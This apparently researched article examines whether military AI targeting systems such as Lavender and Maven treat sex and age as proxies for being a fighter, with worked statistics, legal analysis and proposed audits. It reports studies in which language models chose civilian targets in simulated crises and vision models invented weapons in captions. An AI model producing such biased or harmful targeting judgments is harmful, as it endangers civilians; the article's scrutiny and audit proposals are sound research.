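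Blanchard and Bruun likewise argue that AI in general can reinforce stereotypes even after developers remove sensitive characteristics from the training data. The phone study shows that information about such characteristics can be found in phone data, but only a test of a particular military system could establish whether that system uses it.

### Different cut-offs

Even a score that ignores sex can produce unequal treatment if the army uses different cut-offs for men and women. If the cut-off is 60 for men and 80 for women, a score of 70 puts a man over it but not a woman. Software could easily apply the reported Trump-era rule in this way, since the rule required less certainty about civilian men than about women and children. However, that rule concerned bystanders, and nobody has reported that software applied it.

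A commander can quickly change the threshold for identifying a target without retraining the system, so a test of the software alone may miss the effect of that change. IEMed (2025), a Barcelona institute that studies the Mediterranean region, argues that this threshold affects how well a campaign distinguishes combatants from civilians, even if the system itself works well.

### Captions and pictures

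Some newer systems describe images in words or answer questions about them, and they learn from descriptions that people have written. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drones and language models, covers a data set for producing intelligence text from pictures taken by military drones and ground robots, with 7,192 training images and five captions for each. If the people who write such captions put "military-aged male" instead of "person", a model trained on those captions will do the same. A model trained on transcripts like those of the Uruzgan drone crew, for example, might describe people as "MAMs" from the first frame.

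Developers can also build a questionable assumption into the categories themselves. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) presents a classifier for robots and drones that uses this definition: "A probable terrorist is a human with a gun in our model." It classes anyone without a gun as a civilian. The developers noted that a later version could separate armed servicemen from unknown armed people, but that would not help in Yemen, where nearly all men are armed. The classifier would label nearly all men there, and few women, as probable terrorists, although its definition doesn't mention sex.

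Other distortions come from the choice of pictures. According to *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023), researchers have traced gender bias in activity-recognition software to image collections in which women are mostly shopping and men are mostly shooting. *Eye in the Sky* (2018) describes a drone system for spotting violent people, whose developers recorded 25 volunteers aged 18 to 25 acting out punches, stabbings and shootings. If everyone in the pictures is a young adult, software cannot learn from them to associate violence with youth. But such pictures also include no children playing at fighting, so they give no way to tell how the software would classify a boy with a stick.

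Models can also describe objects that are not in the picture. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared descriptions of pictures that differed only in the person's race and sex. In a scene of someone who might be about to play baseball or commit violence, one model mentioned a non-existent handgun for the Black man and a non-existent knife for the white woman. A single scene cannot establish a pattern, and the invented weapons did not follow sex alone. The example still matters for targeting, because an analyst who reads "handgun" in a caption may take it for an observation.

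### How recent language models handle ambiguous cases

There appears to be no public test in which an image or language model has to tell fighters from civilians who differ only in sex or age. The nearest military test, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), concerns objects. It had three language models play states in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose civilian objects as targets in some simulations. The average number of civilian strikes per simulation ranged from 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 to 3.47 for Llama 3.1. Those models are now old, and the simulations did not require them to judge whether a person was a fighter.

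Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question with a civilian test in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave 11 language models transcripts of emergency calls and asked for a priority on a five-level scale. Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions that differed only in one cue about a person's sex, race or religious appearance. The researchers told the models to consider only the incident.

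Changing the cue moved the rating by an average of 0.015 levels in six scenarios with violence in progress and 0.207 levels in the nine ambiguous scenarios, about 14 times as much. The direction of the change varied. In the English version, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority when he left a bag in a subway station but lowered it when he loitered near a monument. A caller being followed home by a stranger got a higher priority if the caller was a woman.

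The most worrying part of this for targeting is that sex, race and religious dress had most influence when the facts did not settle the answer, which is when the doubt rule is supposed to protect people. But the audit cannot show whether models rate an unknown man as more suspicious than an unknown woman, because the two scenarios designed around a female attacker, a street assault and a stabbing, were both plainly violent. In those scenarios, the sex of the people involved made almost no difference to the ratings.

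### Learning from known fighters and everyone else

An army usually knows some of its enemies, but it has no certified list of civilians. Its training data therefore consist of a small group of known fighters and a large group of unlabelled people, most of them civilians but some undiscovered fighters. Computer scientists call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares such data to medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have.

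The crudest approach treats every unlabelled person as a civilian, much as the NSA treated SKYNET's 100,000 random phone identifiers. This does little harm by itself when targets are rare. If there were 1,000 courier identifiers among Pakistan's 55 million, a random sample of 100,000 would include about two of them.

A better method starts by training software to predict who is on the list of known fighters. For people with a given set of traits, the chance of being on the list equals the chance of being a fighter multiplied by the chance that the army has identified such a fighter. If the army has identified the same share of every kind of fighter, dividing by that share gives the answer:

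Pr(fighter | traits) = Pr(labelled | traits) / *c*

The labelling rate, *c*, is the share of all fighters whom the army has labelled. The formula assumes that the known fighters are a random sample of all fighters, so a fighter's traits don't affect his chance of discovery. It also assumes that nobody on the list is a civilian, which would be false if the list included people the army had killed and then labelled as fighters by default.

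Suppose a district has 2,000 young men and 8,000 other people, with 100 fighters in each group. The army has identified 50 of the 200 fighters, so *c* is 25%.

| | Young men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being a fighter | 5% | 1.25% |
| Known fighters, if a random sample | 25 | 25 |
| Estimated chance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Known fighters, if the army searched mainly among young men | 45 | 5 |
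| Estimated chance | 9% | 0.25% |

With a random sample, the formula gives the right answer for both groups. After the lopsided search, 2.25% of the young men are on the list, and dividing by 25% gives 9%, nearly twice the true figure. The estimate for everyone else is a fifth of the true figure. A young man appears 36 times as likely as anyone else to be a fighter, when he is really four times as likely. The estimated number of fighters is still 200, so analysts who checked it against other intelligence about the size of the enemy force would not find the mistake.

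An army that only wants to rank people by how likely they are to be fighters can still get the order wrong if the fighters it knows about are not a random sample of all fighters. Bekker and Davis explain that, with a random sample, people come out in the right order even without the correction. Suppose 50 of the women and older men regularly visit an arms store, and 20 of these 50 are fighters. The army has found only one in 20 of the fighters outside the young men, so it knows about one of these 20. The software would estimate an 8% chance for this group and 9% for young men in general, although the true figures are 40% and 5%.

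A classifier can still rank people correctly by how likely they are to be fighters when the known fighters it learns from are a biased sample. Bekker and Davis describe a case in which positive examples are harder to find the more they resemble negative ones, as diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose. If an army misses fighters only because they look like civilians in the data, the ranking is still correct, though the estimated probabilities are not. If the army searches mainly among young men, the ranking can also be wrong, because a fighter's chance of being found then depends on age and sex as well as on the strength of the evidence.

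Correcting this would take a separate labelling rate for each group, here 45% for young men and 5% for everyone else, but to calculate those rates the army would need to know how many fighters it has missed in each group. Even the overall rate is partly a guess. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that a shortage of labels can mean either that there are few positive cases or that few of them have been labelled. The 50 known fighters could be a quarter of 200 or a twentieth of 1,000. If analysts assumed 1,000 instead of 200, every estimate would be five times as high, and each young man in the district would appear to have a 45% chance of being a fighter.

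According to *A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model* (2026), the random-sample assumption fails in many practical applications. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a statistical test for it. The test picks out likely positive cases among the unlabelled ones, then checks whether the labelled cases look like a random draw from all the positives. This could expose some lopsided lists, but it would be less useful where the search has long been limited to men, because software trained on almost no female fighters has little basis for identifying the undiscovered ones.

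No public document shows which method any army uses, or whether it corrects for how it found its known fighters.

### Armed men at a hunt and families without phones

SIPRI distinguishes two ways that biased military AI can cause harm. A system may mistake civilians for threats, or it may fail to detect them.

SIPRI's examples of mistaken threats mostly concern customs that outsiders misread. Developers might treat prepaid phone cards as one sign of a fighter, although ordinary people in some communities commonly use them. Groups of men carrying weapons may be hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration. If the training data describe the enemy as groups of young men with guns, the system may class the hunters as lawful targets. Disability can lead to the same kind of mistake, for example when software treats a deaf person's failure to respond to a warning as hostile.

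Civilians can also be missing from the data. A system trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs may not recognise them as people, and one that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present will undercount those without phones. Suppose it counts two people for each active phone. In a building where 60 people, mostly women and children, share ten phones, it would estimate 20. A commander weighing an attack on a fighter next door would then underestimate the number of civilians at risk by two-thirds.

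Men who own phones and travel generate most of the phone records that might look suspicious, so a classifier could wrongly mark them as combatants, which mainly affects compliance with distinction. Women and children who own no phones are missing from the same data and could be left out of the estimate of who might die, which affects proportionality.

War also changes how people normally behave. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Israel's digital tools in Gaza apparently rely on surveillance of the whole population, including data from before the current war. People who have fled their homes may change addresses repeatedly, borrow phones or switch SIM cards. NSA analysts in Pakistan listed frequent SIM changes among the behaviour that interested them, and software trained on peacetime data could easily misclassify a displaced family's habits as an attempt to hide.

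SIPRI took the examples of the hunters and the wheelchair users from earlier literature and from an expert workshop built around hypothetical cases. The examples show how such errors could happen, but they are not reports of errors in actual strikes.

### From strike to label to retraining

These errors could become self-reinforcing if an army retrains its software on the results of its own attacks. Suppose the training data start with 200 correctly labelled fighters. The software flags 100 people, of whom 40 are fighters, and the army kills them all and records them as fighters. The data now contain 300 supposed fighters, a fifth of whom were civilians.

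The software has no recorded mistakes, so the commander lowers the cut-off. In the next round it flags 200 people, including 60 fighters, and the army again kills them all and labels them fighters. Of the 500 supposed fighters in the data, 200 (40%) are now civilians, but the recorded precision is still 100%. If most of those civilians were young men with rifles or prepaid phones, each retraining makes the software treat both as stronger signs of a fighter.

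Users can feed their own assumptions back into a system even when no strike takes place. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a system that learns from users' responses may adopt their individual preferences. An analyst who tends to reject female candidates and approve male ones on the same evidence would gradually teach the software to propose men. The analyst might then take the all-male list as independent confirmation that only men are worth watching.

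There is evidence that armies have used default labels, but no army has published the labels it uses to update a targeting system, so it is an inference that default labels are used in retraining. Labels based on independent investigation of the dead would weaken the loop, because the 60 civilians from the first round would be recorded as mistakes in the new training data.

### Could a model rely less on sex than an analyst does?

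A well-built model might still do better than a hurried analyst. People also use sex and age as shortcuts, sometimes without noticing, as the crew in Uruzgan may have done. Software can apply the same criteria at the end of a shift as at the start. IEMed argues more generally that, in theory, responsibly developed AI could process more data than people can and give analysts a much more rigorous picture of a potential target. Knowing more about what a person does would leave analysts less room for assumptions based on sex and age.

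The police dispatch audit gives this some support. When the facts were clear, the cues made almost no difference to the ratings. The average shift was about eight times as large for DeepSeek V3.2 as for Llama 4 Maverick, so the size of the bias depends partly on which model an organisation chooses.

There is less evidence about the human side. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips and asked them to shoot or hold fire. In half the clips, a man or a woman walked past a soldier and pulled out a phone or a gun. Some clips had a correct or incorrect label made to look like AI output. The person's sex significantly affected whether the cadets chose correctly, but the labels did not.

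The direction of that effect is unclear. The report's text describes more mistakes about men, but its statistical estimates show more mistakes about women. The analysis also combined two kinds of mistake, shooting someone holding a phone and sparing someone holding a gun, so it does not show whether the cadets were more ready to shoot men. The cadets were not hurried, and some complained that the 20-second clips were too slow.

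A proper comparison would give the software and analysts working under time pressure the same case files, including pairs in which a man and a woman had behaved identically. Independent investigators would first need to establish who was a fighter. Researchers could then compare how often the software and the analysts wrongly flagged civilian men and civilian women, especially in the ambiguous files, and whether analysts who saw the software's scores did better than those who did not. A lower overall error rate would not be enough, because in a war where nearly all the fighters are men, software could achieve it by relying on sex more heavily than the analysts do.

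## What is known about AI targeting systems in use?

The two systems with the fullest public records are Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Maven mainly finds objects in video and images and shows them to the people who plan strikes. Neither military publishes how well its software performs, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, who got much of it from unnamed sources.

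### How Lavender is said to score people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and used AI to generate targets. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, an AI system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, roughly one in 60 of Gaza's residents, as suspected militants. The list included low-ranking members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

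Before the war, in a 2021 book, an officer whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had already called for a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

In netzpolitik.org's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The Israeli army sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target. Rehak says the software learns from a small number of confirmed militants and identifies people whose data resemble theirs. The data reportedly include phone locations, payments, surveillance video and family relations.

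Nobody outside the Israeli military has a full list of the factors that raise a person's score. Human Rights Watch took some likely examples from the 2021 book, including belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a post by the legal researcher Emelie Andersin, adds names, nicknames and devices that militants had used.

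None of these lists includes sex or age. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) includes "fighting aged" and "male" as two of the attributes in a model for finding Hamas members, but Elliott, a war crimes researcher, made up that model to show how little a crude one would reveal. In introducing Woodcock's thesis, the University of Amsterdam (2026) stated, as an example of potential bias, that AI is more likely to identify a middle-aged man on a road as a target than a woman on the same road. The public record therefore does not show whether Lavender has a field for sex or age, or picks them up indirectly from other data.

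### What the 10% error rate measures

The officers told Abraham that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit reached this figure by checking a random sample of Lavender's predictions, and the army then approved extensive use of the system.

If the sample came from the people Lavender had flagged, the 10% is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, and the system's precision was 90%. On a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly flagged. That is less than 0.2% of Gaza's civilians, close to the false alarm rate of the weaker version of SKYNET. Lavender's precision could still be far higher than SKYNET's, because fighters were much more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan.

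But the 90% depends on what the unit counted as a correct answer. Andersin writes that, according to inside sources, the army widened its definition of a Hamas operative, and that the list included police and civil defence workers. A checker using the wider definition would have marked a flagged police officer as correct. If one in ten people on the list were workers of this kind with no combat role, civilians would make up 20% of the list instead of 10%.

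An average can also hide large differences within a list. Suppose that 20,000 of the 37,000 people had high scores and that 97% of them were fighters, which leaves 600 errors. The other 3,100 errors would then be among the 17,000 people with lower scores, 18% of whom would be civilians. A commander who relied on the overall figure would be too confident that the people with lower scores, against whom the evidence was weakest, were fighters.

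### The check that the target was male

Abraham's sources said they did not have to check thoroughly why the software had picked someone, or examine thoroughly the raw intelligence behind the choice. One said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. +972 Magazine later wrote in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that many officers had done the same.

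According to the 2024 investigation, as quoted by Iran Daily, reviewers checked a target's sex because they took a flagged woman to be a machine error and a flagged man to be a correct identification. One officer said that once he had checked that the target was a man, he had permission to bomb, subject to an examination of collateral damage.

The first half of this reasoning is sound if the armed wings contain almost no women, but the second half does not follow, because nearly everyone on the list was probably a man, including those listed by mistake. Suppose the list has 33,300 fighters, all male, and 3,700 civilians.

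| Check | Fighters left on the list | Civilians left on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| Sex, if 95% of the civilians are male | 33,300 | 3,515 | 90.5% |
| Sex, if half of the civilians are male | 33,300 | 1,850 | 94.7% |
| Conduct, if it clears 80% of the civilians and 5% of the fighters | 31,635 | 740 | 97.7% |

If 95% of the mistakes are men, the check removes 185 people and leaves 3,515. Learning that a flagged person is male has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 in Bayes' rule, because the list already reflects almost all the information that a person's sex provides. The invented check in the last row uses new evidence about what people do and leaves about a fifth as many civilians on the list.

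A sex check works best when the software has identified the right phone but the wrong person. If a suspect gave his phone to his wife, a reviewer might notice that the user was a woman, but the check would not reveal the error if he gave it to his brother. It would also fail to protect any man whom the software had correctly identified but wrongly marked as a fighter, such as a fighter's relative who often called him.

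If the army wrongly marked a man and missed the error, a strike could kill a whole household with no fighter in it. Abraham's sources said that the army systematically attacked marked people in their homes, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them and helped the army to strike when they came home. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites reports that commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking militant, which could be enough to include everyone in the home.

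### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or to predict who was one. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Analysts, it said, had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law. The military also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. According to *Stop Saying "AI"*, Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

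The military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with what its own officers have said. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool rated people by how likely it estimated they were to be associated with a militant group, and the officer said the unit first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. Software that estimates who is likely to be a militant is making a prediction, even if analysts treat the rating only as a lead and make the identification themselves.

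The two sides may disagree less about the software than about how people used it. Elliott argues that the Israeli military describes what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. Both sides agree that software presented names to people and that a person approved each strike. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. On this account, a tool meant to help analysts became a way to validate targets quickly.

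Elliott supports this with the pace of the campaign. The Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were available for targeting at any one time and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently. His figures give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is very little for a difficult case but 50 times as long as 20 seconds. The calculation suggests that legal review was likely hurried, but it doesn't confirm what the officers said about analysts, who work at an earlier stage.

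Cox, a former military lawyer, criticised the essay in the comments beneath it. He pointed out that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that anonymous sources may be biased or may have seen only part of the process. He thought it just as reasonable to infer that the Israeli military cared about the law and had used technology to improve its targeting. He is right that the accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish what a whole army did. But the officers had first-hand experience, and the military's statement mostly describes rules and directives, which is not evidence that analysts followed them.

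In a RUSI commentary, the researcher Noah Sylvia cautions that nobody can fully test the claims unless Israel opens its systems to outsiders. Sylvia still thinks the number of targets Israel struck is some evidence that people were not thoroughly analysing each one. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) likewise calls the reporting highly limited and difficult to verify.

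### Could a sex check count as verification?

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a fighter or a military objective. Andersin argues in a Lieber Institute post that checking whether someone is male "cannot, under any circumstances" amount to compliance with the rule of distinction. This must be right about the check by itself, because a person's sex does not show whether they belong to an armed force or group, or are taking part in hostilities.

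A defender could reply that the verification had already taken place. The law does not require a person to repeat every step by hand, and a score based on strong enough data might justify a reasonable belief that somebody was a fighter. The sex check would then be a last precaution against an obvious mix-up.

This is the best legal argument for the reported practice, but it has several weaknesses. A sample of past predictions measures how good a list is on average, but the attacker has to decide about one person. Abraham's sources said that officers did not have to look at the intelligence on that person. They also knew that the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none. The Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment requires the army to have thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities, and a score of 85 and the word "male" do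 not describe any activities.

Whether a longer check was "feasible" also matters. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20. That would have slowed the campaign, but a large intelligence service could have managed it, and the army did not have to attack everyone on the list. Elliott observes that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October 2023, so the main threat at that stage was from rockets. A low-ranking suspect asleep at home seldom poses the kind of immediate danger that would excuse a shorter check.

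Human Rights Watch objects more broadly that giving everyone a suspicion score creates presumptions about who is a military target, whereas the law presumes that people are civilians. But an army could score a whole population and still treat every person as a civilian until an analyst found good evidence to the contrary. Scoring reverses the presumption only when a score above the threshold is enough for an attack unless the reviewer finds a reason to stop, and a reviewer who checks only for sex will almost never find one.

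The clearest documented use of sex in Lavender's targeting is in the human review rather than the software. Reviewers reportedly checked that a target was male. Public accounts contain even less about age. They describe no equivalent check that a target was an adult, and the reported check for sex would not have excluded a 15-year-old boy.

### Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find targets in images and video from drones, satellites and other sensors. Google withdrew from the programme in 2018 after protests over its role, and the software company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines these sources on one screen for the people who plan strikes.

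*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars and The Intercept, looks at what happened to civilians in Somalia after the Maven software arrived there in December 2017. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US wars.

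Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the study's figures, which cover strikes attributed to US forces.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

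Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

The rise in the rate is also less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. If the true rate had been one in five throughout, chance alone would produce nine or fewer harmful strikes in 64 about 15% of the time. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that each strike became more dangerous for civilians, though they give no sign that strikes became safer.

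Any of several other changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without new software. In late March 2017, according to The War Horse, a US military news site, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to strike. Until then, the near-certainty standard had applied there. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

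The timing of any rise in strikes and deaths could help show whether the looser rules or the software caused it. The looser rules applied for about eight of the 24 months in the "before" period. If strikes and deaths had already risen in those eight months, the rules would be the more likely cause, while a rise only after December would point more towards the software. Two-year totals cannot show when the rise began. Even monthly counts would leave some doubt, because commanders may have taken time to make use of the looser rules.

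Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish the software's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He concludes, however, that no evidence supports advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

Official figures would be little help. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in an April 2018 airstrike. Airwars' minimum count for the two years after Maven's arrival is about 40 times as high. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The public therefore has no official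 estimates to compare with outside counts, although the campaign has since grown to a record size.

Early versions of the software were also poor at detecting objects. According to Manson, as relayed in the Bot Mutiny summary, the first models' accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures are not specific to Somalia and describe models from almost a decade ago. They measure object recognition, which is much easier than establishing whether a person is a fighter.

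### A vehicle in Barisha

One strike in Syria shows how better detection can put civilians in danger. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026), the version of the study that The Intercept published, reports that Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

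Helicopters hit the vehicle. Barakat lost his right arm, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were killed. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the attack was still a mistake. The commander needed to know who was in the vehicle and what they were doing, and finding it faster did not provide that information. The three men would probably have got home if Maven had missed the vehicle as well.

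The public accounts do not explain why the commander thought the vehicle was hostile. Being near the raid probably counted against it, as being near US special forces counted against the convoy in Uruzgan. All three occupants were men, but nothing published shows that anyone could see this from the air or took it into account.

### Iraq and Iran

A later case shows how hard it can be to trace AI's role. In early February 2024, US strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes him as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes that the US acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI. Weeks after the strikes, a senior US official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but US Central Command later said it "did not know". Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a copy of another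 article from the same investigation, reports that the military conceded in late 2024 that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not".

Al-Rawi may have died near a target that had nothing to do with him. He was a man of fighting age, but that does not mean anyone selected him for it.

Maven was in routine use by 2026, when it reportedly supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes on Iran. "Support" could mean that the software proposed the target, that it found a vehicle in a satellite picture, or only that planners used its map. The total shows how widely the US military used Maven, but not how much it influenced any one decision. The scale still matters because a mistake in 1% of 13,500 strikes would mean 135 mistaken attacks.

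Many of Maven's reported targets are objects, such as vehicles, and a strike on a missile launcher does not depend on anyone's sex or age. Shabibi writes that Maven also enabled the military to recognise "enemy personnel", but a camera can only detect a person. A further step has to classify that person as an enemy, and it could rely on a uniform, a weapon, a location or the look of a grown man. The public accounts do not describe that step. They also do not mention labels for men, women or children in Maven's models, or any rule that treats them differently, so they do not establish whether Maven uses sex and age.

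### The case that AI improves distinction

Supporters of military AI argue that faster processing and better pattern recognition could reduce human error, improve compliance with the law and limit harm to civilians, according to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

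A serious argument supports these claims, since analysts who know more about a person have less need to rely on sex and age. RUSI's Sylvia accepts that, in theory, software could make analysts' decisions much more accurate, provided that they understand how it reached its result and confirm that result with other intelligence. Software could also help identify outdated records. The preliminary investigation attributed the attack on the school in Minab to outdated data, and a program that compared old target records with recent satellite images might have detected the wall between the school and the naval base.

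Reliable facial recognition could help an army find a man it already has good evidence is a fighter, without treating every man of his age nearby as a suspect. Andersin concludes that the technology can make identification more accurate and support compliance with the law, but that its value depends on the conditions. Poor light, movement and bad camera angles make false matches more likely. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but also misses more true ones. Even a correct match establishes only who someone is, so if a bad score put him on the list, facial recognition will help the army find someone who was wrongly listed.

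Supporters can also argue that software feels no anger. One officer who used Lavender said that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. He trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, according to a copy of the Guardian's report in the AI Incident Database. He said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A grieving analyst might well be too quick to identify young men as fighters. But the officer's last remark could also mean that the software made killing easier without making it more accurate. People in his position also still chose the threshold and decided how long to spend on each name.

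The strongest reply to the supporters concerns scale. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay by Ben Daniel in +972 Magazine (2026), argues that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". Even if software makes each strike more precise, Daniel writes, it creates the conditions for many more strikes. By his account, two days into the war the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. After 35 days the army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014 and about three times as many per day.

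The arithmetic partly supports him. If software cut civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but doubled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. A military lawyer could fairly answer that distinction applies to each attack, and that an army may lawfully attack more fighters once it can find them. But that answer holds only if the additional targets are fighters. When an army runs short of targets and lowers its threshold to find more, it has less evidence that the people it adds are fighters than it had for those already on the list.

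Ben Daniel's more plausible argument is that Israel's AI software made strikes easier to approve by supplying a named suspect for each one. He also writes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, which goes further than the evidence. Armies destroyed whole cities long before they had computers, and Netanyahu reportedly told the chief of staff that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

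No public study has compared strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not. The Somalia figures do not support the claim that Maven protected civilians, but so much else changed at the same time that Maven could have brought a modest improvement without it showing in the figures. To find out, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, what it recommended, and who was killed. The armed forces hold records of the first two and have largely kept them secret.

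## Can these proxies be detected and kept out of targeting?

An army that keeps such records could use them to test its own software without publishing anything. It could also review systems before adopting them, verify individual targets more carefully, or have human reviewers check for mistakes. Each of these safeguards would catch some uses of sex and age as proxies but miss others.

### Testing the software

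The easiest test is to count men, women and children at every step, from the people whose data the system holds to the candidates it scores, the names it flags and the names officers approve. If women make up half the population but 2% of the candidates, the selection by sex happened before the scoring began. Counting doesn't require knowing who is a fighter, but it cannot show whether the selection was justified, because an accurate list of an almost all-male armed group would also be almost all male.

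Auditors can also take a real file, change only the recorded sex or age, and run it through the system again. If the cut-off is 70 and changing "male" to "female" lowers the score from 74 to 58, sex decided the case. The audit of police dispatch models used this method, which also doesn't require auditors to know who is a fighter.

It would quickly expose a system like the one Wolf (2025) uses as an illustration in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. A person with nine traits linked to fighters has a 90% chance of being one, but the chance falls to 0.1% if the person has a tenth trait, "being female". Wolf is explaining how traits combine, and the tenth seems only to protect women. But this makes the 90% a figure for men. If equal numbers of men and women had the nine traits, a system that ignored sex would give each of them a chance of about 45%.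 At any cut-off between 45% and 90%, the men would be on the list because they were men. To make sex count only towards protection, an army would first have to score everyone without it.

Changing the sex field has no effect if the developers have deleted it and the software infers sex from calling patterns. Auditors can check whether such inference is possible by trying to predict sex or age from the remaining inputs. With phone data they will probably succeed, as Jahani and colleagues did. To find out whether the software uses that information, auditors could remove the inputs that best predict sex or age, retrain the software, and see who drops off the list and how many fighters it now misses.

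The most direct test compares how often the software wrongly flags civilian men, women and boys. Boys need a separate figure because software may treat a tall 15-year-old as a man. But equal rates are not necessarily the right goal. In a hypothetical district, 400 of the 10,000 men and ten of the 10,000 women are fighters. For both sexes, a classifier correctly flags 80% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians.

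| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 320 | 8 |
| Civilians flagged | 96 | 100 |
| Precision | 77% | 7% |

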